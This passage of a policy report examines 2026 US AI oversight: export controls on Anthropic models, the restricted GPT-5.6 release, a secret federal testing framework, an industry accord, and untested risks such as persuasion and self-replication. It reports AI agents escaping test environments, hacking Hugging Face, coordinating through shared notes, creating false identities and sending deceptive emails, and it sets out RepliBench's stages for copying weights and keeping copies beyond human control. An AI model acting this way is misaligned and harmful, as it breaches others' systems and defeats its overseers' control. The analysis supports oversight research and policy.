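The directive's scope is harder to defend. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals generally, from Chinese officers to Canadian lawyers. In a letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked him to explain. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process set out in the law on emerging technologies. Kessler later answered that "is informed" letters need no interagency review, but that does not explain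 how the department met the conditions of that separate law.

Congress also seemed to doubt that the power existed. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. But together with the bureau's own three opinions, it makes the government's reading look new.

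The International Emergency Economic Powers Act might have suited the purpose better in one respect, because the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. However, the act protects "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers, and it has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

The directive was probably lawful as applied to foreign employees who could handle the weights, but probably unlawful as applied to ordinary customers. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who used Fable 5, sued on 23 June to have it struck down (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before the courts had done much to test them.

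### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to make sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

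OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it announced a limited preview of three models in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Sol was the most powerful of the three. The company said that it had taken this "short-term step" at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. On social media, Altman called the limited release "bad news".

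The models were good at hacking. On one test of writing exploits, Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. When OpenAI tested it on Firefox and on Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore judged it to be below the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety policy. Officials had their own standard for what was dangerous enough to hold back, which they did not publish.

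During the approval process, OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, executives said in the WIRED story *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The executives did not explain how officials decided. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

On 7 July, a source told Axios that OpenAI had permission for a wide release, and the company announced late that night that the models would go public. The White House denied the source's claim in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), dated 8 July. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

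No statute or order required OpenAI to wait. The government's request also went further than the voluntary system in Executive Order 14409, which agencies had not yet built. Under the order, review ends when trusted partners receive a model. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6, and the government was asking the company to keep it from everyone else.

### Whether this was licensing

Critics called the result "de facto licensing", meaning that companies wait for government approval even though no law requires a licence. The term spread among critics across the political spectrum, though their reasons differed.

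The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the fullest case. In it, Adam Conner argued that the administration was deciding what standards models must meet, who could get early access and when the public could use them. He thought OpenAI's consent meant little after what had happened to Anthropic. Conner accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But he worried that officials could use their discretion in secret, for example by approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee.

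In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) objected more to how officials had acted than to the outcome. Frazier argued that people should be able to know a rule before they are punished under it, and that officials should act only where they have clear authority and should treat like cases alike. Frazier thought the directive met none of these standards. The public learned of it from Anthropic, not from the government.

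The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, described the directive as the "mandatory preclearance regime" that Trump's order had disclaimed, with even less process. It also predicted that other countries would build their own AI rather than depend on products Washington could switch off. Some early evidence supported this prediction. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June and lost it days later. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, as concluding that it is "never a good idea to have one option".

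The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought that controls on AI models raised the same free speech problem as the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s. At that time, it helped establish that the First Amendment protects computer code. It acknowledged that real cyber risks might eventually justify limited rules on AI models.

Some critics wanted more regulation. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in Transformer, which is sympathetic to AI safety, argued that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but that this was the worst version of it, arbitrary and after the fact. Anthropic similarly wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute.

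Former allies of the administration complained too. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The Foundation for American Innovation claims in *What Should Be Done* (2026) to have predicted all this when Trump signed the order.

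The government defended its actions by saying it had used compulsion in only one case, where a company had refused to cooperate over a serious risk. It tested models with their developers' consent and lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks. Kessler also told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

The White House was right that no company had to apply for permission. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 without it, and the Commerce Department's action three days later was closer to a product recall than to the refusal of a licence. But officials' own statements weakened their case. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. When a congressman asked how he could make the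 next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order.

That was a polite threat, and it gave any company with a very capable model good reason to wait for approval, whatever the order's terms. "De facto licensing" fairly describes OpenAI's position, and Anthropic's position with Mythos 5 after June. But the term makes the system sound better than it was in one respect, since applicants for a real licence can usually find out the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

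### Whether Anthropic was singled out

Anthropic had reason to suspect that the export controls were motivated by a grudge. Trump had told agencies to stop using its models during the company's February dispute with the Pentagon, and Anthropic was still fighting the "supply-chain risk" label in court when the controls arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

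The government treated the two companies unequally, but part of the difference has a more innocent explanation. OpenAI had been showing officials its new model since before the Anthropic shutdown, and it agreed to wait. The government says Anthropic refused to pause a model that was already on sale. The limits on GPT-5.6 also suggest that officials were not only trying to punish Anthropic. But those limits do not explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on the market without restrictions, if it could do everything in the Amazon report. The department could have settled the question by publishing its tests of both companies' models.

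The Atlantic Council proposed that Congress require something similar. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of broad and ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days without new evidence. The council also warned that companies might stop sharing information with CAISI if officials could use it to shut them down.

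## The unpublished testing framework, August to December 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies until 1 August 2026 to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before release. They met the deadline, but the White House refused to publish the framework, so most public information about it comes from unnamed sources. Around the same time, several AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. The largest incident involved an unreleased model at a stage that the framework does not seem to cover.

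### What the government has confirmed

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official said the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

A lawsuit produced firmer evidence. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, the law on public access to federal records. It sued on 1 September, as it explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied with a letter and a list of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that the government was withholding in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds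 All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. Bot Mutiny is a little-known website, but The Information, which saw the letter, also reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The list includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could have early access to a covered model. The messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September.

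The first date on the list is the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5 to some customers, so officials were probably approving partners for those models before the framework existed. The last date shows that they were still approving partners in September. The list does not name the models or the partners, so outsiders cannot tell which model was the first to go through the finished framework.

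### What unnamed sources reported

Officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia at the White House on 4 August. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies, also lists Microsoft as a participant. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

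Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account of the framework's contents. A covered model must be closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private. It must also have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. The last two conditions are not clearly defined, as someone familiar with the briefing also told Nolan.

"State-of-the-art" is a poor measure of danger because it depends on what other companies have built. A closed model released in December with the hacking skills of April's Claude Mythos Preview might no longer be state of the art, but it could still break into a hospital network running outdated software. The July 2023 commitments had a similar flaw because they covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier".

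Axios also described the rules for the review, which can last up to 30 days. The model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several offices would take part, and companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they plan to release.

"Employees" would have limited access to the model during this time. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would restrict how companies use unreleased models internally. But the order had asked for rules against leaks by insiders while the government holds a model, so the limit may apply only to people working on the review.

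Several outlets with their own sources reported that open models were exempt. The storage and access rules are less well supported because they come mainly from Axios. All the reports describe what officials told companies in early August, and some people at the briefing expected the framework to change as the technology developed.

### Whether the definition reaches beyond hacking

The executive order covers a model once its cyber capabilities cross a classified threshold. The phrase "national security risks" is much broader, and most people would take it to include help with biological weapons.

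The narrow reading is still more likely. The agencies wrote the framework to carry out the order, which the White House had described in a statement quoted by PBS as a way for companies to share "cutting-edge cyber models". The people who spoke to Axios may have been paraphrasing the cyber threshold.

On the other hand, officials who cared only about hacking could easily have written "cyber risks". The framework is also voluntary, so they needed no extra legal authority to invite a company to submit a model that was dangerous for another reason.

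The difference would matter to a company whose closed model was excellent at designing viruses but mediocre at hacking. The framework would apply to that company only on the broad reading. Even then, the company could not be sure that anyone would test the model's biological abilities, since the order provides only for a cyber test. Nobody outside the process can tell which reading is correct without the text, and even the text may not be enough if the companies are right that definitions are missing.

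### The exemption for open models

The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released, an exemption also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). But *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies at the briefing they were considering extending the framework to open models. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question the government had not answered.

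Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American framework was always unlikely to reach them, because it works only on companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The administration has considered other measures against Chinese models, including a rule that would let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

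That reasoning does not justify exempting American open models, whose developers could take part as easily as OpenAI does. Early review is arguably more valuable for open models. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The reported wording protects open models only after release, so it would allow officials to invite developers to submit them beforehand.

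Some developers of open models thought the exemption would let them catch up with fewer obstacles, while others feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

Nvidia, a major American developer of open models, was at the briefing, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Lutnick and Bessent the week before. The timing suggests that Nvidia may have influenced the exemption, but it is not strong evidence.

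### The pause in CAISI's public reports

Outsiders had already lost another source of information. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources.

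A White House spokeswoman did not deny the report and said only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. Some officials complained that the order had assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

The pause is hard to justify on security grounds alone. CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek contained scores but no usable attack, and the centre could have reported on new American models in the same way. Without such reports, the public must rely largely on the companies' own accounts or on foreign testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

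### The reasons for secrecy

The White House offered little public explanation for withholding the framework. It declined to comment to Axios and did not answer Semafor's questions. Mitchell reported two arguments for withholding it: that publication could harm national security and that the document was still evolving.

In its October letter, the government gave formal legal grounds. It wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and would reveal confidential business information, internal advice and communications with the president. It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information.

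Keeping the cyber test secret is easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret, because developers could game a published test. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had also criticised Biden's reporting duty, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The exemption that the government invoked protects only classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or only part of it may be classified. If only part is classified, they could presumably release the rest, but they maintained in the letter that they could not reasonably separate anything for release.

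Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, called final agency decisions like this one "textbook public records". That is a good argument against the claim about internal advice, since the protection for such advice normally covers discussion before a decision, but it does not address the claim about classified information.

The government has a better case for withholding the names of trusted partners, which it says come from confidential customer lists. Companies have an ordinary commercial interest in keeping their customers private. But a journalist would need the names to check whether officials were favouring political allies or excluding a firm they disliked.

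The legal basis for the framework is also secret. The government identified a draft executive order from 24 May as the relevant record, but withheld it partly because it contains discussion with Justice Department lawyers. An earlier 132-page release, in September, was almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in it except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims.

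### Objections from companies, legislators and researchers

Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. A voluntary system depends on companies taking part, and a developer that has never seen the confidentiality rules has little reason to hand over its most valuable product. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules.

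Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned". Josh Becker, a California state senator, filed a declaration supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute pointed out that the public could not judge the quality of the government's tests or know who had helped design the framework.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". He objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought the result would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything Biden had done.

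In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework. More than two dozen organisations signed it, including the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, and Public Citizen, which usually wants more of it. These two disagree about how strict the rules should be, but neither can argue for or against the framework's terms without having read them.

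Officials had reportedly planned a public event in August to promote the framework. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it.

### AI agents that broke out of tests

In late July, OpenAI announced that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Mitchell, Hugging Face later attributed 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July to the two models. Nolan reported that an unreleased model was partly responsible.

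OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents that were struggling with security tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes turned into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial solutions and divided work.

Anthropic then confirmed three similar incidents with its own models. In early August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's service and made unauthorised changes during a cyber test. Irregular, the contractor running Meta's test, had accidentally left the model with internet access. The firm stressed that this was a configuration error, as in Anthropic's cases, and that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment. The distinction matters for assigning blame and preventing a repeat, but it does not change the harm to the company whose system was breached.

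The British government's AI Security Institute also had trouble during its cyber tests in July, when it counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, so ordinary customers would have been less likely to see this behaviour. The institute could not fully explain why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets, and it began building stronger network controls and live monitoring.

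American officials who test covered models could have the same kind of accident. A secure environment and detailed logs would help, but it is unclear from the reports whether the framework is meant to prevent models from escaping or only to prevent people from stealing them.

### Why the review would come too late

The order ties government access to a model's planned release, and officials reportedly lengthened the delay between a company's first tests and that access by asking for nearly finished models. Suppose a company starts testing a new model's hacking skills in May and plans to give the model to outside partners on 15 October. The government's 30-day window would open on 15 September, about four months after testing began, and the model could already have broken into a computer system during that time.

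OpenAI's experience was similar. In late June, officials were reviewing its customer list for GPT-5.6 before allowing a wider release. By then, AI agents in the company's internal tests had been leaving each other notes for weeks. The order gave the government no role in how OpenAI ran those tests.

Reviewing a model late has good reasons behind it. Results from an early version may not apply to the product that customers receive, and each additional group of testers adds a place from which a model could escape or be stolen. But these reasons also support a separate safeguard for the testing stage. Officials could ask companies to meet a standard for isolating their test environments and to report any breach within a few days. No published account of the framework mentions either measure.

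Applying the cyber threshold in May would not have identified this problem. A test of offensive cyber capability measures whether a model can break into a computer when asked. The worrying part at Hugging Face was that the agents broke in without being asked, and organised themselves to do it.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a separate voluntary agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. This agreement comes closer to the testing stage. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the July 2023 commitments, did not sign it.

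The signatories promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. The accord also includes protections against "unintended system access", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This phrase seems to describe what happened at Hugging Face.

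Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood "that they have to self-police", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord left open the possibility of turning the promises into law later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said after the meeting that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

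A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. It adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the NSA's director leads the work on the cyber threshold, so intelligence officials lead both efforts.

On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

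The accord improves on the framework in one important way, because an auditor could examine a company's testing methods long before the company releases a model. But the companies set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still have no findings a year later. Under the reported terms, the auditors give their findings to a committee of the company's own board. The terms do not require the company to show the findings to the government or the public, or to delay a model if the findings are bad.

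### The position in December 2026

By early December, the federal government had two voluntary systems for the most capable models. One was secret, and the other had not yet reached its first deadlines. Outside government contracts, no published executive instrument required a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, report the results or disclose that a model had escaped during testing.

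The administration could still use export controls to force a company to restrict a model, as it had with Anthropic in June. It could also demand information under the Defense Production Act until 11 December, or longer if Congress extended that power again. Companies deciding whether to volunteer a model for review therefore knew that officials could use these powers if they refused, but most had not seen the testing framework they would be agreeing to.

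## Persuasion, autonomy, self-replication and automated research: what is left out

In Executive Order 14409, Trump told officials to measure only one dangerous capability, hacking. Federal instruments have covered other capabilities only weakly or briefly. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report any tests of self-replication, until Trump revoked it. Biden's 2024 memorandum covered autonomy and automated AI research only where the results were malicious or dangerous. Officials have had to look for evasion of oversight only in foreign models and the government's own systems. No president has clearly asked anyone to test for persuasion.

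Researchers now have good evidence on several of these capabilities. Much of it comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests many of the same American models as CAISI.

### What the persuasion experiments found

The largest study of persuasive chatbots, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), ran from December 2024 to May 2025. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 AI models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged up to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues and were balanced between left and right. For comparison, a control group had no persuasive conversation.

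A conversation lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, so someone who would otherwise have given a rating of 50 would have given about 59. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points for people who disagreed at the start. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

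Tailoring arguments to each person's details, which many people worry will make AI persuasive, added less than one point to the persuasive effect. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked better, but those facts were often wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

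Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small open model more persuasive by having it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and using a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the small model had taken about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the general reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. A compute threshold is therefore a poor way to find persuasive models.

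### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether chatbots are more persuasive than good human campaigners. Leading AI models and several groups of people each tried to change participants' minds in typed conversations about British policy. The study measured how far each moved opinions compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

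| Human persuaders | Shift the humans achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They were also coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but they still lost.

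The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a human, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

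Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The remaining effect of one conversation is small, but a campaign could hold another just before an election.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom talked to a model that urged them to sign a real petition. The conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The effect came mostly from people who already agreed with the cause.

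The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing their opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign. A government test that measured only opinions could therefore underestimate a model that was good at mobilising people who already agreed.

All of these experiments used paid participants. Outside a study, few people will spend 14 minutes, the typical conversation length in the first debating study, arguing about housing policy with a campaign's chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that reaching people may matter more than how persuasive each message is. The difficulty of reaching them is a good reason to doubt that chatbots are already deciding elections. But people already talk to chatbots every week for other reasons, so a chatbot company that wanted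 to influence its users would already have an audience.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's safety policy originally tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy, but the company removed it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

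OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company would instead address persuasion by relying on its rules for how models behave, restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse such as influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue rather than a core risk.

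The decision follows from OpenAI's definition. A model that swung a close election might kill nobody and cause no measurable economic damage, and voters could choose differently next time. But the definition is a poor guide for a government, which must protect elections whether or not anyone dies. OpenAI also wanted society to deal with much of the problem, while the federal government had no programme for measuring it, so there is a risk that each leaves the work to the other.

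OpenAI's remaining measures also depend on its control over its own products. A campaign that retrained a small open model could ignore the company's usage rules, and OpenAI's investigators would never see the conversations.

### The case for and against a federal persuasion test

It is hard to decide how persuasive a model must be before it is dangerous. The ability to break into a well-defended network is a fairly clear threshold, but persuasion is a matter of degree, and teachers, doctors and charities want to be more persuasive. Outperforming human experts would be a natural threshold, but leading models already do so in typed conversation, so it would no longer distinguish an alarming new model from an ordinary one.

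Google DeepMind nonetheless set a threshold in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped the subject. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a warning level for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in particular high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. This definition leaves a great deal to the company's judgement, as does OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, which depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. Few people would drop biological testing for that reason.

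Officials could also test without setting a threshold. CAISI published scores for DeepSeek's models in 2025 without deciding what score would be too dangerous. Regular persuasion tests would show whether models were quickly becoming more persuasive and whether one company's model was far ahead of the others.

Free speech is a more serious objection. The First Amendment protects most political persuasion, including much that is misleading. Officials who delayed a model's release because it was too persuasive would be restricting speech for its effect on listeners, and a court would probably be hostile to that. Even testing for persuasiveness could cause trouble if federal employees had to choose political positions for a model to promote. Trump's officials would be especially likely to object, given their stance on misinformation.

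These problems count much more against restrictions than against measurement. Testing doesn't stop anyone from speaking, and testers can avoid party politics. In a 2026 experiment, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues offered people a £1 bonus and measured how much they gave to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. The experiment used fewer than 3,000 participants, which is within the means of a federal agency.

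Existing law covers some of the worst uses of a persuasive model. Fraud law punishes people who lie to get money, and election law bars foreign nationals from spending money on American campaigns. Both apply whatever technology the offender used. But prosecutors have to identify the offender, usually after the money has gone or the votes have been counted. These laws also do not cover an American who uses a chatbot to mislead voters about tax policy, which is mostly legal. There may be good reasons to keep it legal, but the public would still benefit from knowing how well chatbots can mislead voters.

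Federal officials have mostly relied on labels to deal with AI deception. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. If that holds for conversations, labels will tell people where a message came from but do little to weaken its influence.

In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, sent the White House proposals that went much further than testing. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) call for a ban on models capable of "superhuman persuasion and manipulation". The Federal Trade Commission would first use its power to demand information from companies whose models it suspected of harmful manipulation, and Congress would then allow the commission to impose penalties. The institute presented this as a way to carry out Trump's policy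 of keeping AI free from "engineered social agendas". The Action Plan did not adopt the ban.

The institute did not define "superhuman". If it means better than the best humans at changing opinions in text, the ban would probably cover general models such as Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the debating experiments. Its developer might be able to comply by making the model write slowly and briefly, but that would also make it worse at writing software or explaining a contract. A ban this broad needs stronger evidence of harm outside experiments than anyone has yet produced, but the first step, asking companies what they know about their models' persuasiveness, needs much less evidence.

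### Self-replication, stage by stage

Nobody can safely test self-replication by letting a model loose on the internet. AISI's *RepliBench* instead breaks it into smaller tasks, which a model attempts in a closed environment with simulated versions of outside services where possible. The tasks cover four things a model would need to do:

- obtain a copy of its own weights;
- get the money or computing power to run a new copy;
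- install and start the copy on another computer;
- keep the copy running and out of human control.

The tests fall into 20 groups. When AISI allowed ten attempts at each task, the best model in its first round scored above 50% in 15 of the groups, and in nine of them at the hardest level. Models were good at dealing with cloud computing providers but failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use.

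Results have improved quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the groups, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. These two did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. The figures cover only models released up to October 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and its successors, so they probably understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

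A high score does not prove that a model could replicate in the real world. The model would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing, and the real stages are harder than the simplified tasks. A low score is more informative, because a model that fails the simplified tasks probably cannot replicate. As models pass more of the tasks, developers lose that reassurance and have to rely on other safeguards.

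### The arguments over testing self-replication

One reason to leave self-replication out is that, as of late 2025, AISI had no evidence of a model spontaneously attempting to copy itself. This became less reassuring after the incidents of summer 2026, when models broke into real systems or acted against real people without being asked to. As companies and AISI described them, none of these incidents was an attempt at self-replication, but they showed that testers could not count on models to stay within their instructions.

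Another argument is that a copy does no harm by itself. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but keeps "autonomous replication and adaptation" in a lower category for further research because it considers its account of how harm would happen not yet developed enough. On this view, a copied model becomes dangerous only by doing something else, such as hacking, which the company already tests for.

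This overlooks that a company can switch off its own model if it finds the model helping criminals or acting strangely, but cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. Self-replication therefore makes every other danger harder to stop, even if it adds no new way to hurt anyone. The Future of Life Institute also proposed a compulsory off-switch for advanced AI systems, which would have to work on such copies to be of much use.

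The institute wanted a moratorium on developing future systems that might escape human control, including those able to replicate or improve themselves. The RepliBench results show that such a rule would be hard to write, because models can already do many of the separate tasks that replication requires. Officials would need to decide which combination of tasks was too dangerous, and they could not do that sensibly without running the tests first.

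### Would a cyber test catch the same models?

A model that is good at hacking would probably also be good at much of self-replication, because taking weights from a secure system and keeping hidden access to someone else's computer are both hacking tasks. Among closed models from the leading companies, the ones closest to replicating themselves are therefore likely to be the ones that cross the NSA's cyber threshold. This is the best argument that the narrow threshold does little harm.

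But the NSA would learn only that such a model was good at hacking, because the order does not require it to test whether the model can earn money, pass an identity check or start a working copy of itself. These tests would add little work once the agency had the model. AISI built RepliBench with its own open-source testing software, so American officials could build on the same software.

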